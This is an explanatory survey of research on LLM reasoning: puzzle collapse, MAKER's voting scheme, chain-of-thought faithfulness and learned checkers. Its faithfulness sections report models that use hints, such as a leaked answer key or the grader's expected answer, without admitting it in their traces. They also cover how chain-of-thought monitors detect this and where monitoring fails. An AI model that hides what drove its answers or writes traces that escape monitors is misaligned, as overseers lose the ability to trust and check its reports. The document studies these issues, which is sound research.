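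### Objections and Apple's reply

Lawsen's paper replies to Apple's, and he says the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. One objection is that at about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 or 13 disks at most, so failures above that size don't measure reasoning ability. Models also sometimes stopped early. One output read, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

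The token limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not the collapse. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well before they reached the limit. He suggests that they cut their answers short anyway, but that would not explain the illegal moves that the simulator detected early in the lists.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. Apple tested versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models zero for failing to solve them. Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than any valid one, although the simulator did not check whether solutions were the shortest.

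Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. This is the better method for anyone who needs the moves, because an interpreter carries out every step exactly and a proof by induction can show that the recursive program is correct for any number of disks. But a correct program does not show that the model could have executed the steps itself. The program is also a textbook example, and Shojaee and colleagues think standard versions of it are probably in the training data.

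In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because River Crossing performance had mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. They also responded to the criticism that supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm added nothing because models had already memorised it. In a second experiment, they found that supplying an algorithm for Checker Jumping did not help either. However, that algorithm was a trial-and-error search with backtracking, so following it still meant exploring many dead ends. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about whether models can execute a given algorithm than the Tower of Hanoi result.

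They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to test whether random sampling caused the collapse. With eight disks, it failed every time, compared with a success rate of 18.2% with sampling. In Blocks World with four blocks, it succeeded in 44.1% of attempts with sampling but collapsed again without it. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. It lets some attempts avoid a mistake that the model would otherwise repeat every time.

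### Replications and newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles when the task was split into short requests, which should have helped if long outputs were the problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) asked the model for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the previous one had reached. In ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, the model failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from four disks on, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without reaching the goal.

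When tested only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved those with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. The version with five pairs and a boat for three was the hardest because it leaves very few legal routes. The 100-pair puzzle is far longer but easier, because at almost every point there are several safe ways to continue. A formula that depends only on the number of steps can't account for this.

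Collapse has also appeared in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle. It reports that accuracy was high on easy instances but dropped rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a difficulty threshold that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the thresholds may have changed.

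Utsho and colleagues argue that an abrupt drop in accuracy suggests a model relies on pattern matching, because real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually. Their own formula undermines this argument for the Tower of Hanoi. They assume that the success rate is roughly $p$ to the power of the number of moves, where $p$ is the accuracy per move, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that executes the right algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a collapse, although the method is the same throughout. They also define the threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, so any declining curve will have one.

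There is also a problem with the checking procedure they print for Checker Jumping. The rules allow a counter to jump only over one of the opposite colour, but the procedure tests only that the square in between is occupied. It is unsound because it would accept an illegal jump over a counter of the same colour, so accuracy on that puzzle may be overstated.

### MAKER's million steps

Meyerson and colleagues, at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, treated error accumulation as an engineering problem. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

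MAKER requests one move at a time from the model. Each request contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns a move and the resulting position, which ordinary software inserts into the next request, so the model never has to read a long history. With the procedure supplied, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, unlike in Apple's experiments. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also split the task, but they reused Apple's basic prompts with minor changes. Those prompts give the rules without a procedure, which probably explains much of the difference.

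Even with the task split into small steps, a model with 99% accuracy per move would have only about a one in $10^{4577}$ chance of a perfect run. MAKER therefore asks the model for each move several times, counts the answers as votes, and accepts an answer as soon as it has $k$ more votes than any other.

Suppose that on each vote the right answer comes up with probability $p$ and a single wrong answer with probability $1-p$. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ votes ahead. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The original sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so it also gives the odds of the whole contest:

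$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With $s$ steps, all of which must succeed, the probability of a perfect run is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

At $p = 0.99$, a single vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer. A lead of three votes raises the odds to $99^3$, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 steps, that still gives about 1.08 expected errors and only a 34% chance of none. A lead of four votes raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of no errors to about 99%.

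| Required lead $k$ | Perfect run at $p = 0.99$ | Perfect run at $p = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

The extra reliability takes little additional computation. A lead of four at $p = 0.99$ takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, or roughly 4.3 million requests in all. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. The accumulation argument therefore doesn't apply to MAKER, because its error rate after correction falls as the task gets longer.

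Voting on longer pieces would be much more expensive, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. At $p = 0.99$, a list of 1,000 moves is almost never entirely right, so right answers rarely get votes. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would cost about 23,000 times as much for the same $k$.

MAKER also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. In the full run, answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. One discarded answer shows that a long trace can fail to correct a simple error. The model concluded early on that it could move disk 2, which was under disk 1. It then found three legal moves, although according to the instructions there should have been exactly one. It rechecked the position repeatedly, made the same mistake each time, and reached the 2,048-token limit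 before finishing its answer.

### When voting fails

Voting favors whichever answer the model gives most often, so when that answer is wrong, more votes make it more likely to win. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, and less than a 2% chance when the required lead is ten. The right answer does not need a majority, but it has to be more common than any single wrong answer. It can win with 40% if the other votes are spread over several wrong answers.

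The average success rate doesn't show whether this holds at every step, because errors may be scattered or concentrated on a few steps. Voting corrects scattered errors but can select a wrong answer on steps where errors are concentrated. Meyerson and colleagues found some clustering. If errors had been spread evenly, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two steps. This happened on many more steps when they accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, and on fewer when they discarded such answers.

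Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. MAKER describes each peg as a list that ends with the top disk, and in some answers the model misread one of the lists and took disk 14 for the top disk when it was disk 2. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, which is illegal. The votes went to three candidates, one right and two wrong. Both wrong candidates had the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so MAKER counted them as separate answers. If the positions had matched, their votes would have been combined against the right answer. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing as the researchers drew more samples. A short program that checked moves against the rules would have rejected both wrong candidates without any vote.

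The probability of a perfect run therefore depends on an assumption about every one of the 1,048,575 steps. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on a random sample of 10,000 steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is good evidence that such steps are rare. But one is enough to ruin the run, and the sample would miss any particular one 99% of the time. They could also measure the success rate easily because, unlike most users, they already knew the right answer at each step.

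The researchers also gave the model the method in the prompt, telling it to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. This rule works for any even number of disks. The researchers say models often suggest it themselves, but in the experiment the model only had to apply it. They describe this as a test of execution and leave devising plans, which they call insight, to later work.

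In a preliminary experiment, the model also chose how to divide the work. GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and combined the results. With more votes, accuracy rose to 100% on the five-digit problems tested and about 95% on the six-digit ones. Here too, voting works only if the candidates include good proposals and most voters prefer them. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks divide into steps small enough for this to work.

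## Whether the written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

A reasoning trace often reads like a person working through a problem, so readers tend to take it as a reason to believe the answer. How good a reason it is depends on whether the steps are valid, whether the answer depends on them, and whether the trace reports what determined the answer. The answer can be right even when the trace fails any one of these tests.

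### Three properties of a trace

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) defines validity formally. A reasoning step is a pair $\langle s, i \rangle$, where $s$ is a set of statements and $i$ is a statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every statement in every $s$ comes from the information given or from an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each $i$ follows logically from its $s$. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets 1/4, which is right, but the step is invalid because the same method would incorrectly turn 13/35 into 1/5.

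A model's answer depends causally on its written reasoning if changing the reasoning would change the answer. Suppose a model writes that six boxes of seven eggs hold 42 eggs, then adds five loose eggs and answers 47. A researcher changes the 42 to 45 and has the model continue from there. If the model still answers 47, its answer did not depend on that line, even though the original line was correct.

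Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reports what determined the answer. If the prompt contains an answer key, a model could take the answer from it and write a correct derivation that never mentions the key. The answer and every step would be correct, but the trace would give a false impression of where the answer came from, and careful reading would not reveal this. As Yu and colleagues point out, agreement between a trace and an answer cannot establish what caused the answer, so researchers have to change something and see what happens.

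### Hint experiments

Researchers usually test written reasoning by changing the prompt. They ask a question with and without a hint, pick out the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, before there were reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks. The features shifted the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people use this result, treats it as evidence against the simple view that the question produces the written reasoning and that reasoning alone produces the answer.

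In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Where reinforcement learning had increased the use of hints, the traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

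Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer for a given question. One hint attributed it to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as question metadata, as the answer the automated grader expected, or as the contents of a stolen answer key. (The sixth kind moved the target answer to position A and added no text, so Young left it out of the main analysis.)

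The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified 69.7% of the reasoning traces in these cases as acknowledging the hint. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for the stolen key and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. Model size explained very little of the variation.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model account for the difference. The judging method clearly affects the rate. A second classifier, which accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, while Sonnet gave 53.9%. Sonnet had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint, so it could reject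 a trace that mentions the professor but claims to reach the same answer independently, while the classifier could accept it. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

Reasoning training seems to help. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports a score of 81.7% on the professor hint for the reasoning model QwQ 32B, against 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary chat model. But acknowledgments often appear only in the trace, which users may not see. By a rough keyword count, Young found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the raw traces of their main models.

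*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this method, arguing that failing to mention a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a step-by-step narrative to capture all of a network's computation. A trace might leave out one influence and report the others accurately. This is a fair objection to calling the whole trace false, but a reader still can't learn from such a trace whether the answer came from the professor.

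### Changing a step in the trace

Hint experiments test what a trace reports. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tests whether the answer depends on the trace. Jia and Mu took traces that had led to right answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The corruption might change a number, reverse a conclusion or rule out the right answer.

They mainly tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model without special reasoning training. It followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 22.3% on the academic questions of MMLU and 40.9% on the harder reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Its normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed the corrupted step more often on tasks it found harder. The type of corruption mattered much less than the difficulty of the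 task. Numerical changes led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate on GSM8K.

In the other cases, the model either ignored the corrupted step or explicitly corrected it. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell the two apart. The share of recoveries classified as ignoring the step ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions they gave to the model that classified the results. Those instructions did not affect the split between right and wrong final answers. Jia and Mu also tested a small reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and found that it carried fewer errors through to the answer.

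When a model recovers from a mistake, the rest of its trace may still have been useful, because the model can redo the calculation in the text it writes next. Given these results, a visible mistake is weak evidence of a wrong answer on an easy question and stronger evidence on a hard one, where the model is more likely to have built on the mistake.

### Models trained on irrelevant traces

Ordinary language is too ambiguous for a program to check every step of a typical reasoning trace. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* had explored it, and the resulting path. Each line of the record shows the algorithm either adding a square to its list of candidates or finishing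 with one, along with the square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal. A program could therefore replay a model's trace and detect any illegal operation.

A model trained on 500,000 mazes without loops found a legal path in 79.9% of new ones, and 97.7% of those right answers came with a valid trace. A second model, trained on grids with randomly placed walls, solved 56.2% of new grids, and 81.1% of those right answers had valid traces. Valid traces were even less common among right answers to problems that needed longer searches than a model had seen in training. In a separate experiment on mazes without loops, a model solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those solutions had valid traces.

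The researchers then shuffled the traces, so each maze kept its own correct path but came with the record of a search through an unrelated maze. Models trained this way never produced a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or better.

| Trained and tested on | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Grids with random walls | not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

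Mixing correct and swapped traces in the training data made accuracy worse than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more for accuracy than their meaning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces more valid. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on random walls with correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered the share of its correct answers that had valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%. That share rose slightly for the model trained on mazes without loops.

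The swapped-trace result shows that a trace can improve a model's accuracy without containing any reasoning about the problem. Better scores after training on traces are therefore not evidence that the traces explain the answers. Kambhampati and colleagues report similar results for question answering with fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, so the effect isn't limited to mazes or to models trained from scratch.

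But the experiments don't show that ordinary traces are irrelevant. The researchers trained the swapped-trace models to write irrelevant text, while an ordinary reasoning model starts from human writing in which steps usually bear on conclusions. They also didn't corrupt the correct-trace models' traces during testing, so they didn't measure how much those models' answers depended on the traces. The standard of validity was also strict, since a trace failed if it had one illegal operation among thousands of tokens.

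The share of right answers with valid traces measures how well correctness predicts validity, although the paper treats it as a measure of how well validity predicts correctness. In this setting, a right answer is weak evidence of a valid trace. A valid trace does guarantee a right answer, because under the checks the paper lists, a trace passes only if its operations are legal and the model's path matches the path they produce, so the model's path must be legal too.

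### Right answers and full proofs

In mathematics, the same gap appears between competitions that grade only a final number and those that grade a complete argument. By early 2025, the best reasoning models matched or beat top human contestants on the AIME, an American competition that grades only the final number. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) then gave several of these models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release, and had experts grade the full solutions. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%.

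Part of the difference arises because olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, so the comparison does not show how many of the models' correct AIME answers rested on bad arguments. It still shows that high scores for final numerical answers were a poor guide to whether the same models could write a proof.

These scores no longer reflect what models can do. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with complete proofs in ordinary language. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts, which is expensive at scale. A fluent proof from a stronger model still needs the same check, and its mistakes may be harder to find.

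### When the computation has to be written down

Many hint experiments use hints that a model can follow without any written reasoning, so it isn't surprising that traces often leave them out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that harder tasks should be different, because a model cannot solve some of them without writing out its reasoning. The limits on fixed-depth transformers described earlier give this argument some theoretical support.

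In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the argument on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. Each prompt also contained one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as one that gave 4,056 as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

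For each clue, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer when it had to respond immediately. If this was 1% or less, they counted the clue as requiring written reasoning. Of the 21,272 runs with such clues, only three had a trace that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

This is a weaker standard than faithfulness. METR gives the made-up example of a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and a trace in which the model claims that a dream suggested multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the computation, although it gives a false source for it. When the researchers required the models to say in the trace that they were using a clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The researchers used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues more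 often, which may have affected how openly the models discussed them.

A visible computation may still be enough for someone who monitors a model. METR had another model, o3, read each trace without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used it. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. But if only one run in a thousand used a clue, a detector with these rates would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

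In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot reports a similar pattern in newer models. They often followed simple hints without saying so, but rarely did this when the hint took substantial computation to decode. Dhoot also found that models differ in which tasks require written reasoning. The argument therefore gives less protection as models learn to do more without writing, and it assumes that what they do write stays readable. OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability in 2026, so findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

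### What needs to be faithful

Faithfulness does not matter for a complete proof that passes a sound check. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, whether the model found the proof by careful reasoning, remembered it or came across it by chance. Similarly, one multiplication confirms the factors of 8,633, whatever the trace contains. A faithful trace can also describe faulty reasoning. For example, a model might simplify 13/35 to 1/5 by crossing out the threes, and accurately write that it had done so.

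To serve as an argument for the answer, a trace needs valid steps with no gaps, and the reader must be able to check them. For some kinds of problem, a solver can check each step. An unchecked trace can do harm. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not verify the model's answers were more likely to accept them, even when they were wrong, if they saw the trace or a summary of it.

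Faithfulness is essential when the question is how a model reached its answer. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's ethnicity. The trace may contain a valid argument based on income and debts, and the bank might have made the same decision, but ethnicity could still have played a part. To find out, the bank needs either evidence that the trace reports what determined the decision or experiments that change the applicant's ethnicity and leave everything else the same.

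A designer can also build some of this dependence into the system. Creswell and Shanahan divided reasoning between separately trained language models. One selects statements from the supplied information by number, so it can't invent any. Another draws an inference from the selected statements alone, without seeing the question. A third produces the answer from the final inference and the list of choices, also without seeing the question at that point. The selected statements and inferences are therefore the inputs to the next stage, and a reader can inspect them all.

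This guarantees that the trace is connected, but the trace is valid only if every inference is logically correct. The researchers say they cannot ensure this because a trained model draws the inferences. The system answered 88.1% of questions correctly on a set of logic problems and 78.1% on a set of school science questions.

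## Learned checkers and models that check themselves

Few people will read thousands of tokens to check that every step of a trace is valid, so developers often give the job to another trained model. This model can read ordinary prose, which a proof assistant can't, but it makes mistakes.

### How a learned checker scores an answer

Some learned checkers take a question and a complete solution and output a single number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model gives a score like this to each step. Developers train both kinds on labelled solutions. Final answers are easy to label when an answer key exists, but labelling steps requires someone to find the first mistake. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, usually $-\ln p$ for a right example with score $p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. For a score of 0.9, the penalty is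 about 0.11 if the example is right and 2.3 if it is wrong.

Labeling each step of a solution can catch errors that don't change the final answer. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid but gives the right answer, 1/4, so a checker trained only on final answers would be taught to treat it as a good solution.

A system can sample several solutions and return the one with the highest score, or return only those above a threshold. Unlike voting, this can select an answer that the model gave only once. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes two further uses of process reward models: steering a search through partial solutions and training the generator. It also cites earlier work in which step labels produced better results than labels on final answers alone.

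### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a share $\pi$ of the model's answers is right, the share of accepted answers that is right is

$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

If a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 60% of the answers it checks are right, it accepts 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones out of every hundred, so about 93% of the answers it accepts are right. If only 5% are right, the same checker accepts 4.75 right answers and 9.5 wrong ones, and the figure falls to about 33%. The reliability of accepted answers therefore depends on the share of answers that were right before checking, as well as on the checker's error rates. A developer who measures the checker on easy questions will overestimate how reliable its accepted answers are on hard ones.

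Retrying can make this worse. Suppose a model gets the same 60% of questions right on every attempt and the other 40% wrong, and the checker's errors vary randomly from one attempt to the next. With one attempt per question, 93% of the accepted answers are right. With up to ten attempts, the checker will accept a wrong answer on 65% of the questions the model can't solve, and only about 70% of the accepted answers will be right. With unlimited attempts, the figure falls to 60%, the same as with no checker. A sound checker never accepts a wrong answer, however many attempts the model makes.

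### GPT-4 as its own checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, then among the strongest models, could improve its answers by checking them. It used puzzles whose answers ordinary software can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Graph colouring requires giving connected points different colours. Blocksworld involves restacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with obscure names for the actions and objects.

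GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate request, and received any criticism before its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's judgment with a sound checker. In one version, they told the model only that its answer was wrong. In another, they gave it the original question again with no feedback.

| Problems solved (of 100) | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, "wrong" as feedback | Sound checker, no feedback |
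|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 did worse because it was too strict as a checker. It rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings in a test, so the system usually discarded a right answer and was left with a later, worse one when time ran out.

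In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of right answers and 10.4% of wrong ones, close to the rates in the example above. At a 5% success rate, only about 29% of the answers it accepted would be right. This estimate is rough because Stechly and colleagues measured the error rates on a wider range of problems than the success rate. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld even though GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of wrong plans there, probably because 40% of its first attempts were right.

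More detailed feedback made little difference, and in two of the domains it lowered performance. Most of the gain came from making many guesses and having a sound checker pick out the right one.

### Shared errors between generator and checker

Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4, but a better checker may still share the generator's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Each model checked answers from every model, including its own, with the source hidden. Models accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers accepted each generator's errors.

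Better reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at checking its own answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that reasoning training can strengthen this bias. Stronger models were less effective at checking themselves but more effective at checking models from other families.

The same problem can distort test results when one model grades another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. They overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that roughly 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small judges came from accepting wrong answers.

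A second checker helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Suppose each checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, as above, and the system requires both to accept. If their errors are independent, together they accept 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. When 5% of the model's answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 33% to 83%. If both checkers make exactly the same errors, that share stays at 33%.

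The evidence on how much different checkers' errors overlap is mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models checked agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These overlaps, which the paper calls surprisingly low, do not show that the errors are independent. If overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all the errors either model makes, two independent checkers that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by only about 11%.

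*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models, even when set to high effort, repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a decision model. Decision models are a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The paper's results don't show why the errors were shared. Human raters may have disagreed on the same items, in which case some of the apparent errors may be problems with the labels.

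A verifier's errors can also repeat across samples from a single model. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) took eight answers to each question from a small Qwen model and found a correlation of 0.53 between the verifier's errors on them. The eight answers therefore carried as much information about those errors as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent ones. The errors were most correlated where answers needed parsing, as with fractions and square roots. The verifier seems to have been a program that matches answers against a key, so a learned checker might behave differently.

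### Signs of correctness inside the model

A checker can also read the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split reasoning traces at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check" and labelled the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each label from the hidden state at the end of its piece.

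The probes' discrimination scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were mostly above 0.7 on new examples from the dataset they had trained on. One exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. When the model stopped reasoning as soon as a probe was confident enough, it used up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Without this early stopping, the models often kept reasoning after reaching a right answer, although their hidden states already contained evidence that it was right.

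But a probe is also a learned checker, and how well it works depends on the data. For one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on similar problems but 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely better than chance. Its confidence was also much less accurate on AIME problems. Zhang and colleagues found that probes did not transfer reliably between mathematics and logic.

Some of the signal appears before the model states an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass text through the same layers several times. A probe that read the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response scored 0.758 at predicting whether the eventual answer would be right. A classifier that read only the text scored 0.641, so part of the signal was visible in the text, perhaps because some questions are recognisably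 harder. The estimate is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

A developer who can read the signal may not be able to use it to correct the model. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it could abandon a line of search and go back. By the end of a trace, probes predicted success with a score of about 0.94. The researchers then pushed the model's hidden states in the directions associated with correct reasoning, but none consistently improved its answers.

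### What training can guarantee

These experiments measure error rates, and learning theorists study when training can guarantee a low one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* defines a verifier as a function that takes a problem and the steps so far and outputs YES if the latest step follows legitimately from them and NO otherwise. If an earlier step was wrong, the function may output anything. To check a trace, a program runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, and the first NO marks the first wrong step.

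The theorems assume that each step can be checked locally, from the problem and the steps before it. They also assume that a perfect verifier exists somewhere in a known set $H$ of candidates. Suppose the training traces are independent random draws from some distribution, each labelled with its first wrong step, if there is one. The learner picks any candidate that gets them all right. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this verifier makes errors on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new traces from the same distribution, provided that the number of training traces $m$ satisfies

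$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

In the proof, a candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ gets all $m$ traces right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them gets all $m$ traces right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The condition on $m$ keeps this at or below $\delta$.

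About 70,000 labelled traces are enough when there are $2^{1000}$ candidates and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 1%. The formula requires nearly eight trillion for a network with seven billion 16-bit weights, if every setting of the weights counts as a candidate. Such a network may learn to check well from far less data, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

### When the generator reacts to the checker

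The guarantee covers only traces from the training distribution, and using the checker can lead the model to produce traces outside it. If the model receives feedback that a particular step is wrong, it can revise that step until the checker accepts the trace. The revised traces may be unlike any in the training data, and each attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake.

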